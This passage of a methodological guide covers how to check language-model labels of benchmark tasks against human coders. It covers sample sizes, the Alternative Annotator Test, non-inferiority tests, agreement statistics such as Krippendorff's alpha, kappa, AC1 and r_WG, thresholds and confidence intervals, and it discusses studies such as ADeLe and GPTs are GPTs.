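ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the coding software, gives an example with four equally common labels (p = 0.25) and a minimum alpha of 0.8. The part in square brackets is then 3.96 / 0.15 − 0.8 = 25.6. Multiplying it by 2 × 1.645², or about 5.41, gives 139 codings. The safest reading is that both people code 139 tasks. With a minimum alpha of 0.667, the number falls to 81. For more than two coders, the number of coders replaces the 2 at the front of the formula, so three coders with a minimum alpha of 0.8 gives 208.

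Rare labels need far larger samples. If only 5% of tasks have a property, the same formula gives a sample size of 560 tasks with two coders. For a six-level scale like ADeLe's, it gives 189 even if all the levels are equally common. The ADeLe check used only 50 questions per scale. The formula considers one label at a time and ignores how far apart two ratings are, so it is only a rough guide for ordered scales. Still, these figures suggest that a difference of a few hundredths between two rows of the table means little.

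Researchers need fewer tasks if they deliberately include more from the rare levels. Zhou and colleagues did this by requiring at least three questions per level, presumably going by GPT-4o's labels, since no others existed yet. That minimum was too small. On the mind-modelling scale, 27 of the questions got a 0 from both the consensus and GPT-4o, and only one had a consensus level of 5, which is too few to show whether coders recognise that level reliably.

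A minimum of 15 or 20 tasks per level would be more informative. The researcher then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating agreement across the whole benchmark. If level 5 makes up 2% of the benchmark but 20% of the sample, each level 5 task should get a tenth of the weight it would have in an unweighted average. The sample also needs plenty of tasks that the model labelled 0, because any tasks where it overlooked the property will be among them.

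### The check of GPT-4o's quality flags

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller check on a different set of labels. Before coding the properties, they had GPT-4o rate all 21,996 questions in the original collection from 1 to 5 on three aspects: whether the recorded answer was accurate, whether the question was objective, and whether it was unambiguous. For each aspect, one researcher with a background in computer science reviewed 50 questions chosen at random from those GPT-4o had given the lowest rating.

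| GPT-4o's complaint | Judge agreed | Judge disagreed | Judge was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | 32% | 6% | 62% |
| The question is not objective | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| The question is ambiguous | 70% | 22% | 8% |

On answer accuracy, the judge agreed with 16 of GPT-4o's flags, disagreed with 3 and could not decide on 31. GPT-4o was right in 84% of the cases the judge could decide. Across all 50 flags, the true figure could be anywhere from 32% to 94%, even if the judge made no mistakes. The undecided questions are probably the harder ones, so there is little reason to expect that GPT-4o did as well on them.

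Zhou and colleagues found the result satisfactory and removed every question with the lowest rating on any of the three aspects, 16% of the collection. This may have been a sensible way to clean a large dataset, but the check is weak evidence of GPT-4o's reliability as a coder. The judge reviewed GPT-4o's ratings instead of rating the questions independently, which makes agreement more likely. The judge also saw only flagged questions, so the check doesn't measure how many bad questions GPT-4o missed. Adding a second judge with the relevant expertise and a random sample of unflagged questions would have addressed most of these problems.

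### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement score does not by itself show whether a model can replace a human coder. A score of 0.75 may be excellent for a property on which people barely agree and poor for one that anyone can read off the task. The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues devised, uses the human coders themselves as the benchmark:

1. At least three people label a random sample of tasks. Between 50 and 100 tasks are usually enough.
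2. The researcher sets one person aside and, for each task, measures how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people. The researcher does the same for the model's label. For categories, the match is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from theirs.
3. The researcher calculates the share of tasks on which the model matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
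4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost and effort that the model saves.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

This solves the problem with ADeLe's two averages, because the model and the person are both compared with the same remaining coders. But the result depends heavily on ε. Suppose that in a sample of 100 tasks, the model matches the other coders better than the person does on 15, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 80% and the person's is 85%. If ε is 0.2, the model has to beat 65%, and 80% is well above that. If ε is 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and 80% is not significantly higher in a sample of this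 size.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The test is more lenient when the human coders are experts because experts cost more to replace and their labels are a more reliable standard. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε across their datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify ε before they see any results.

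On nine of the ten datasets in the main experiments, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results for individual properties were more mixed. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the tested models passed on features related to colour but did poorly on features related to shape. A researcher coding 25 task properties should expect similarly mixed results and test each property separately.

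A pass can also be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, human coders gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed the test for this property because it gave the top score about as often, although its ratings across the dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones. Similarly, a model that labels nearly every task "not novel" could pass on a benchmark with few novel tasks. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare labels, which works only if the sample contains enough of them.

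Even a good model is likely to fail when the human coders disagree a lot among themselves, because it becomes hard to establish who matches the others better. After a failure, the researcher should check the human agreement first and may have to return to the codebook.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Another approach is to test whether replacing one of the human coders with the model changes how much the group agrees. This requires an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test, which can miss a real difference when the sample is small. The researcher first sets a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. The model passes only if the data rule out a change larger than that margin in either direction.

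He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, applied this idea to Krippendorff's alpha. They calculated alpha for a group of people, then replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated alpha on many resamples of the items. They took the margin from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people. The model passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with and without it. It failed on judging the truth of political statements, even though alpha was 0.098 without the model and 0.100 with it, because the results varied too much for the narrow margin.

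These groups agreed so little that passing the test means little. On the political statements, replacing a person with random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. The group had 43 people, and any one coder has less influence in a larger group. The calculation also treats each resample as a new observation, so a researcher can make the test easier to pass by resampling more often, without collecting more labels. The study's minimum sample size of 32 items per resample is too low to reuse. He, Leng and colleagues got it by entering 0.95 as z in their version of Bloch and Kraemer's formula, but the correct value is 1.645, which gives 95 items.

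Equivalence is also an odd requirement for a coder, since a model can fail because it agrees with the people more consistently than they agree with one another. Researchers usually need to know whether the model makes the labels noticeably worse. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore propose a non-inferiority test, which rules out only a harmful drop in agreement. The researcher repeatedly resamples the tasks, draws at least three human labels for each, and calculates alpha before and after replacing one of the labels with the model's. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the people's alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so alpha may fall by 0.03. The model passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within this limit.

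The method does not require the same people to code every task, or a record of who coded what, so it would suit a rotating design like ADeLe's. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, which is twice as many as ADeLe has per scale. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for the model to preserve.

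For most task properties, a non-inferiority test is better. The Alternative Annotator Test is more useful when each member of a fixed group of coders has coded enough tasks, because it also shows which coders the model outperforms. Both tests compare the model with the coders' shared judgments, so if the coders all misunderstand a task in the same way, a model that understands it will score worse.

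### When the model knows the subject better than the coders

That situation is increasingly likely, because benchmarks now contain many questions that few people can answer. When a model and a non-expert disagree about such a question, the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which one is wrong.

When the model and the human coders disagree, it helps to establish whether the disagreement is about the codebook's categories or about the task itself. One of the ADeLe questions concerns the results of fertilization. The human consensus rated its demand for applied-science knowledge at 0, and GPT-4o rated it at 4. More knowledge of biology would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the question belongs to applied science at all. The codebook lists biology under the natural sciences and medicine under the applied ones, which supports the human rating. If the dispute is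 instead over how many steps a proof requires, a model that can write the proof may well be right.

A model's success on a task is poor evidence of whose label is better. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o answered correctly but had rated two or more levels away from the human consensus. They argue that these cases support GPT-4o's ratings over the human ones, because it had rated the questions as easier. In their own list of examples, however, GPT-4o had rated the questions as harder. By their reasoning, its correct answers would then support the human ratings, although a correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence either way.

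The best remedy is to match coders to tasks, so that chemists code chemistry and lawyers code law. If that is too expensive, coders can work from a reference solution, so they can judge what a task requires without solving it. The codebook should also let them answer "cannot tell". The judge of GPT-4o's quality flags had that option and used it for 31 of the accuracy flags, which was most of them. A forced choice would have replaced those answers with guesses that couldn't be distinguished from real judgments.

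When a researcher can afford only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that expert's labels as the standard and recruiting several non-experts to code the same tasks. The researcher then tests whether the model's labels or the non-experts' labels are closer to the expert's. If the model passes, the researcher can justify using it instead of non-experts, but the test does not show that the model is as good as a second expert.

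Experts can also settle disagreements after the coding. They should see both labels and the reasons for them without knowing which came from the model, because a fluent explanation from a well-known model could easily sway them. They should also review some of the tasks on which the model and the non-expert coders agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors that the two share.

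Some tasks will be too hard for any available expert to code. The researcher should leave these tasks out of the agreement figures, report how many there were, and not claim that the model's labels are reliable for tasks of that kind.

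## Choosing and computing an agreement statistic

When the human coders and the model have labelled the same tasks, the researcher needs a statistic that measures how closely their labels match. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, cite a count of 39 such statistics for unordered categories alone. The choice of statistic can decide whether a model appears reliable.

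Suppose a human coder and a model each label the same 100 tasks by whether they require a novel idea. Each marks 10 tasks as requiring one, and 6 of those tasks are marked by both.

| | Human: present | Human: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: present | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Model: absent | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Common statistics put the agreement in this table at 0.92, 0.56 or 0.90.

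### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of tasks to which both coders give the same label, here (6 + 86) / 100 = 92%. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two coders who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree on half the tasks on average. Chance agreement is higher when both coders use one label much more often than the other. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two coders who each assign it at random to 95% of the items will agree on 90.5% of them on average.

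Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. In the table, each coder marks 10% of the tasks. By chance, they would both mark a given task 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. We would expect 82 agreements by chance, and the coders reached 92, which is 10 of the 18 possible beyond chance.

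### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different coders gave the same task. D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the sample.

For unordered labels, two labels either match (a disagreement of 0) or don't (a disagreement of 1). The coders in the table differ on 8 of 100 tasks, so D_o is 0.08. Together they produced 200 labels, of which 20 are "present" and 180 "absent". The chance that two labels drawn from this pool differ is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.181, which is again about 0.56. For two coders and two labels, Krippendorff gives a shortcut:

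α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0 and 1 labels, and d is the number of tasks on which the coders differ.

Kappa and alpha differ when one coder uses a label more often than the other. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two researchers screened 15 studies for a literature review. One accepted 4 studies, and the other accepted the same 4 plus 5 more. They agreed on 67% of the studies, with a kappa of 0.39 and an alpha of 0.34. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own acceptance rate, so it doesn't penalize part of the disagreement caused by the difference in those rates.

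Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha, or its close relative Scott's pi, for judging whether a coding procedure is reliable, because every disagreement makes the labels harder to reproduce. They see a use for kappa when coders have different biases, since a share recommended by both an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one deserves more confidence than a share recommended by two optimists. But a researcher who wants a model to stand in for human coders needs to know if it marks tasks twice as often as they do, so alpha is the better default. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels, which suits designs where coders rotate.

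Alpha includes a correction for sample size. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, object that the correction gives smaller samples higher scores, other things being equal. It does, but the effect is tiny at the sample sizes that matter here. The correction adds 0.002 in the table above, and would add about 0.02 if the sample had 10 tasks.

### Alpha for ordered levels and quantities

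On a scale from 0 to 5, confusing a 2 with a 3 is a smaller mistake than confusing a 0 with a 5. The nominal version of alpha described above counts both mistakes equally. Other versions replace the 0-or-1 disagreement with a squared distance, which changes both D_o and D_e.

The interval version uses the squared difference between the two numbers, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. The ordinal version assumes only that they are in order, and measures the distance between two levels by how many labels lie between them:

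distance = (labels at the lower level) / 2 + (labels at any levels in between) + (labels at the higher level) / 2

Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two levels by adding half the labels at each of them to all the labels in between, and then squares it. In one of Krippendorff's examples, coders used the lowest level 9 times, the next 13 times and the third 10 times, so the distance from the lowest level to the third is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5 before squaring. The fourth level has 5 labels, the fifth none and the sixth 3, so the distance from the fourth to the sixth is only 2.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 4. Ordinal alpha therefore gives little weight to confusion between rarely used levels. If most tasks barely have a property, a model could mix up the top levels without lowering ordinal alpha much.

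The choice of version can change alpha greatly. When five coders rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, Hayes and Krippendorff calculated an ordinal alpha of 0.76 and a nominal alpha of 0.48 from the same ratings. The ordinal value was higher because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. A researcher should choose the version that fits the codebook's scale before seeing the results, since comparing several and keeping the highest would overstate the agreement.

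### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers often compare a model's ratings with human ratings by calculating a correlation. González-Prieto and colleagues explain that Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow any straight line, Y = a + bX, whereas agreement requires the line Y = X.

Suppose a human coder uses levels 0 to 4 equally often on 100 tasks and the model always rates one level higher. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both a perfect 1, although the two never give the same rating. Interval alpha is 0.78, and nominal alpha is −0.21, which is worse than chance.

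The shift does no harm if the analysis only ranks tasks from least to most demanding, but it matters if the analysis selects tasks at level 3 or above, or compares a task's level with an AI system's ability on the same scale. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, has a similar limitation because it measures whether coders' ratings rise and fall together. Lombard and colleagues report a consensus that it is unsuitable for measuring agreement between coders.

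### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy for the low values that kappa gives when one label is rare. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels,

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = 2π(1 − π)

and π is the average share of tasks that the coders mark. Feng and Zhao explain the reasoning behind the term. Coders guess only on some tasks, and when two coders both guess between two labels, they agree half the time. Gwet estimates how often they guess by dividing π(1 − π) by its largest possible value, 1/4. Coders who use both labels equally often therefore count as guessing all the time, and coders who nearly always use the same label count as guessing rarely.

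In the table, π is 0.10, so the estimated rate of guessing is 0.09 / 0.25, or 36%. Half of that gives a P_e of 0.18, compared with 0.82 for kappa. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.90.

The next table compares the statistics on four sets of labels.

| Labels for 100 tasks | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coder marks 10, with 6 in common | 92% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
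| Each coder marks 50, with 46 in common | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Each coder marks 10, with 1 in common | 82% | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| Human marks 10, model marks none | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The first two rows each have 8 disagreements, but kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.84 when the property is present in about half the tasks. In the third row, the coders agree exactly as often as they would by chance, so kappa is 0. Lombard and colleagues use the same pattern, with the labels reversed, to show that coders can have high agreement and a kappa of 0. In the last row, a model that never detects the property gets an AC1 of 0.89, almost the same as a model that detects it in 6 of the 10 tasks where it is present.

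### Is the low value a paradox or a warning?

Coders can agree on 92% of tasks and still get a low kappa or alpha, which critics of these statistics call a paradox. Zhao, Liu and Deng analysed 22 agreement statistics in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, and Krippendorff and his critics have argued about them since. The critics mainly object to how kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement. In *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that both statistics assume coders deliberately label at random as much as possible, which people who read each item before labelling it don't do. Feng and Zhao add that coders can be expected to guess more when the coding is difficult, but that alpha's estimate of chance agreement falls.

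Zhao and colleagues report a 2022 experiment that also supports the critics. It regrouped the work of individual coders into 384 coding sessions and compared seven statistics with a measure of true reliability. Percent agreement accounted for about 84% of the variation in true reliability, while kappa, alpha and Scott's pi each accounted for about 31%. Those three were almost as strongly related to how evenly the labels were distributed, which had no effect on true reliability.

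Krippendorff replies in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) that when labels hardly vary, they contain little information about reliability. The paper proposes ways to measure that information, much as researchers calculate the power of a statistical test. In the extreme case, two coders who label every task "absent" agree perfectly, but nobody can tell whether either would recognise a task that has the property. Alpha can't be calculated because the expected disagreement is zero. González-Prieto and colleagues quote Krippendorff as saying that percent agreement has no valid interpretation as reliability, "not even when it measures 100%".

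Feng and Zhao respond that low values of alpha persist even in data that contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what reliability means. The critics define it as the consistency of the coders, while Krippendorff defines it as the degree to which researchers can rely on the data and treats agreement only as evidence of it.

Artstein and Poesio side with Krippendorff on rare labels. They accept that the result is surprising, because coders can be right about nearly every item and still score close to 0. But they consider the low score justified, since reliable coders have to be able to tell the categories apart. When two coders mark the same share of items, kappa is

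δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

where δ is the share of items that both mark and ε is the share that only the first coder marks (which equals the share that only the second marks). In the table of 100 tasks, this is 0.06 / 0.10 − 0.04 / 0.90, or 0.60 − 0.04. For a rare property, kappa is therefore close to the share of one coder's marked tasks that the other coder also marked. The coders agreed on only 6 out of 10, and 0.56 is a fair description of that.

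Each side is partly right, as a calculation shows. Suppose two coders each label 95% of tasks correctly, whether or not the property is present, and make their mistakes independently.

| Tasks that have the property | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | One coder's marked tasks that really have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |

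The critics are right that kappa is a poor measure of a coder's skill, since kappa changes between rows while skill stays the same. But the labels become less useful as the property becomes rarer. When only 2% of tasks have it, nearly three quarters of the marked tasks are false positives, because there are so many more tasks without the property that can be marked by mistake. Kappa reflects this decline by falling, whereas AC1 rises slightly.

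Researchers usually code tasks to compare those that have a property with those that lack it. If most of the tasks marked as having the property were marked by mistake, the comparison will fail, however well the coders labeled the rest. For this purpose, the low kappa or alpha is a correct warning about the labels for this benchmark, but the same codebook might work well on a benchmark where the property is more common.

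The 2022 experiment does not overturn this conclusion. Its measure of true reliability closely followed how often coders were correct and was unaffected by how common each label was, so percent agreement was likely to do well when judged against it. The experiment is better evidence against using alpha to compare the skill of coders who worked on different material.

*How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) favours AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered levels, and Brennan and Prediger's coefficient, because both remain steadier when coders use the categories unevenly. But as the table shows, a score can stay steady while the labels become less useful. The "prevalence-adjusted" kappa, PABAK, has the same problem. With two labels it equals 2P_o − 1, which is just percent agreement on a different scale, and it gives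 0.84 for the original 100 tasks.

It is more informative to report agreement on each label separately. Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024), in *Taming our wild data*, describe two coders who judged whether 250 Twitter posts with hashtags suggesting sarcasm really were sarcastic. They agreed on 91% of the posts, but kappa and alpha were both 0.60. The F-score, which for one label is

2 × (items both coders gave the label) / (total times the two coders used it)

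was 0.95 for "sarcastic" and 0.66 for "not sarcastic". The coders had trouble with the rarer label, and neither the 91% nor the 0.60 alone would have revealed which one it was. For the original 100 tasks, the F-score is 12 / 20 = 0.60 for "present" and 172 / 180 = 0.96 for "absent".

### What r_WG measures on a 0 to 5 scale

Some researchers use r_WG for ordered levels, as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe. The formula for each task is:

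r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings that one task received, and σ² is the variance that random rating would produce. The usual null distribution is uniform, meaning random raters would use every level equally often. With K levels, its variance is (K² − 1) / 12. A scale from 0 to 5 has six levels, so σ² is 35/12, or about 2.92.

The results also depend on how the researcher calculates s². The sample variance divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of ratings. With two ratings, it equals half the squared difference between them. The constructed examples below use the sample variance and follow from the formula. They are not results from ADeLe.

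If two coders always differ by exactly one level, s² is 0.5 on every task and r_WG is 1 − 0.5 / 2.92, or about 0.83. These coders would pass the usual standard of 0.7 even though they never give a task the same rating.

Suppose that both coders ignore the tasks and pick 2 or 3 at random. They match half the time, which scores 1, and differ by one level half the time, which scores 0.83. The average score is about 0.91, but alpha is close to 0 because the ratings are unrelated to the tasks. Dividing by the number of ratings, rather than by that number minus one, would raise the scores to about 0.91 for the coders who always differ and 0.96 for those who guess.

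The score is high because the uniform null compares the guessing coders with people who pick at random from all six levels. The guessing coders agree far better than that only because they never use four of the levels. Adding unused levels raises the score further. If the codebook's scale ran from 0 to 10, σ² would be 10, and the same random choices between 2 and 3 would give an average score of 0.975. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that a good statistic should depend on the levels that coders use, and r_WG with a uniform null does not.

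A high average r_WG can therefore come from quite different patterns of agreement. A model could match GPT-4o's average of 0.86 on ADeLe by giving the same rating as the human consensus on 18% of tasks and missing by one level on the rest. Readers need alpha or the full table of ratings to rule that out, because r_WG measures only how close the ratings are, not whether the coders can tell tasks apart.

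Alpha can be low even when the coders are careful. If every task in a benchmark really belongs at level 2 or 3, two careful coders may differ only on borderline cases and still get a low alpha. r_WG correctly indicates that their ratings are close, so it is useful as a second statistic, provided the researcher reports the null distribution and the variance convention.

### How high should the coefficient be?

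Krippendorff's thresholds are the most common in content analysis. He recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, and accepts values between 0.667 and 0.80 only for tentative conclusions. An alpha of 0.80 means that coders disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, and 0.667 means a third as much.

The thresholds are conventions, and no calculation shows that an analysis becomes trustworthy at 0.80. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff and call his description of the lower boundary "highly tentative and cautious". Krippendorff later wrote that even 0.80 is "a pretty low standard". Lombard and colleagues cite another textbook, which concludes that everyone would accept 0.90, most would accept 0.80 in most situations, and there is no consensus on lower values.

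The scale by Landis and Koch, which is popular in medicine, is much more lenient:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

A kappa of 0.56 is "moderate" on this scale, but an alpha of 0.56 is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. A researcher who chooses a scale after seeing the result can pick the one that describes it more favourably.

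Zhao and colleagues argue against fixed cut-offs, partly because a threshold for one statistic doesn't carry over to another. The same labels can have an AC1 of 0.90 and an alpha of 0.56. They also argue that a fixed cut-off favours properties whose labels are evenly split. To reach an alpha of 0.80, two coders need to agree on about 90% of tasks if they each mark half of them as having the property, 96.4% if they each mark 10%, and 99.2% if they each mark 2%. A field that published only results above 0.80 would end up studying mostly common properties.

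How much agreement is enough also depends on what the labels are for. Van Enschot and colleagues accept lower agreement in exploratory work than in tests of a hypothesis. A researcher who uses labels to pick tasks for a person to read can tolerate many mistakes, because the reader will catch them. If the labels are the only evidence that novelty explains why AI systems fail, 0.80 may be too low.

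Thresholds are still useful if the researcher sets them before the coding and explains why the analysis can tolerate the disagreement they allow. For a study that draws conclusions from the labels, 0.80 is a sensible starting point. A property that scores between 0.667 and 0.80 can stay in the analysis with a clear warning. If a property scores below 0.667, revising the codebook or dropping the property is usually better than looking for a more favourable statistic.

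### Confidence intervals

The coefficient from a sample of tasks is only an estimate of what it would be for the whole benchmark. Bootstrapping is a common way to measure the uncertainty. For 100 tasks, a simple version works as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate alpha for this new set, keeping all the labels of each task together.
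3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Take the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of the results fall. These are the limits of a 95% interval.

Hayes and Krippendorff use a variant that draws pairs of labels instead of whole tasks. For the newspaper ratings, they found an alpha of 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated a probability of about 1% that the true value was below 0.70 and 95% that it was below 0.80. The ratings would therefore be safe to use if the required minimum were 0.70, but almost certainly not if it were 0.80.

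They consider it irrelevant to test whether agreement is better than chance, although researchers often do. Coders who understand the language of the codebook will nearly always beat chance, and an alpha of 0.3 can be highly statistically significant in a large sample. The lower limit of alpha's confidence interval is the figure to compare with the threshold.

The confidence interval for kappa is very wide when a property is rare. For the original table of 100 tasks, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.83, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. If half the tasks had the property and the coders still disagreed on 8, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.95. The first interval is wider because it depends almost entirely on the 14 tasks that at least one coder marked. Sampling more tasks that are likely to have the property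 narrows the interval much faster than adding tasks at random, but the bootstrap then has to draw from each group of tasks separately.

Bootstrap intervals are approximate. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, found that a jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient with one unit left out at a time, gives much better intervals for alpha than the usual bootstrap. Neither method accounts for the choice of coders. An interval based on two people and one model shows how much alpha might change with different tasks, but not how much it might change with two other people, who might read the codebook differently.

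### Why each property needs its own coefficient

A study that codes 25 properties should report an agreement coefficient for each one. Lombard and colleagues warn that a single overall figure can hide properties with unacceptably low agreement. In one review they cite, 36% of the articles reported only an overall figure.

Unlike averaging the separate results, pooling the labels of several properties into one calculation can show agreement above chance when no single property has any. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 90 have a clear scoring rule and 10 need a novel idea. Two coders assign labels at random at these rates. For each property, they agree on 82% of tasks, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. If the researcher pools the 200 pairs of labels, half of all the labels are "present", so the expected agreement falls to 50%. The observed agreement is still 82%, so kappa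 rises to (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

The coders have only distinguished a common property from a rare one, and can't identify which tasks have either. The same problem can arise when a researcher pools benchmarks that differ greatly in how common a property is. If the analysis will compare tasks within each benchmark, the researcher should calculate agreement within each benchmark too.

### Which statistics to report

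The right statistics depend on the type of property.

| Type of property | Main coefficient | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, such as internet access | Nominal alpha | The two-by-two table, percent agreement, and an F-score for each label |
| Ordinal, such as levels 0 to 5 | Ordinal alpha | The full table of ratings, the shares that match exactly and within one level, and the average signed difference |
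| Numeric, such as expert time | Interval alpha, on logarithms for times | The average signed difference and the typical size of the error |

Each coefficient should come with a 95% interval, the number of tasks and the number of coders. The rule for binary properties also applies to properties with several unordered categories, but the table is larger. Interval alpha can replace ordinal alpha if the codebook gives a reason to treat the levels as evenly spaced. The average signed difference (the model's rating minus the human rating) shows whether the model tends to rate too high or too low.

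Task times need to be converted to logarithms because a few long tasks would otherwise dominate the result. If a model estimates 10 hours for a task that takes 8, the difference is 120 minutes and its square is 14,400. If it estimates 10 minutes for a task that takes 1, the square is only 81, even though the estimate is ten times the actual time. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is much larger. Reporting the share of estimates within a factor of two of the human time also makes the result easier to interpret.

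Researchers can report AC1, r_WG or kappa beside alpha when readers want to compare a study with earlier ones that used them, but none of them should replace alpha. If alpha is low because a property is rare, the two-by-two table will show how many of the marked tasks the coders disagree on. If there are too few marked tasks to judge, the researcher needs more tasks that have the property rather than a different coefficient.

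## What comparisons of model and human coders have found

In some published comparisons, language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but in others the agreement is much worse. Only some of these studies coded tasks. The rest coded speeches, interviews or field reports, which is similar work because the coder also reads an item and applies a written definition to it.

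### Job tasks and their exposure to AI

The best-known comparison on tasks comes from labour economics. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023) examined which tasks in American jobs a language model could speed up. It labelled 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations, for "exposure". A task is E1 (directly exposed) if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built on the model, and E0 otherwise.

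An early version of GPT-4 applied the codebook, as did the researchers and experienced annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The table compares the human labels with GPT-4's under three ways of scoring a task.

| Score for each task | Agreement | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for E1, otherwise 0 | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| 1 for E1, 0.5 for E2, 0 for E0 | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| 1 for E1 or E2, 0 for E0 | 82.1% | 0.65 |

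The first row is another case where percent agreement is misleading. GPT-4 and the human coders agreed about direct exposure on 81% of tasks, but the correlation of 0.22 suggests that they often rated different tasks as exposed.

These results are hard to judge because the published comparison doesn't include one person's labels against another's. The people also mostly labelled general activities without knowing the occupation, while GPT-4 labelled each task together with its occupation. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques in person and online merchants who e-mail confirmations. This difference may have lowered the agreement, but the researchers had also adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its labels closer to a set of human labels, which probably raised it.

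Some disagreements came from gaps in the rules. People and GPT-4 tended to differ on meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before a model could help. They also tended to differ on decisions that regulation or custom reserves for a person, and on tasks that existing software already handles, such as making reservations. Clearer rules could settle all of these disagreements by stating whether such obstacles and alternatives count. Eloundou and colleagues used the human labels for their main results but didn't treat either the human or the GPT-4 labels as the truth, partly because the annotators knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs.

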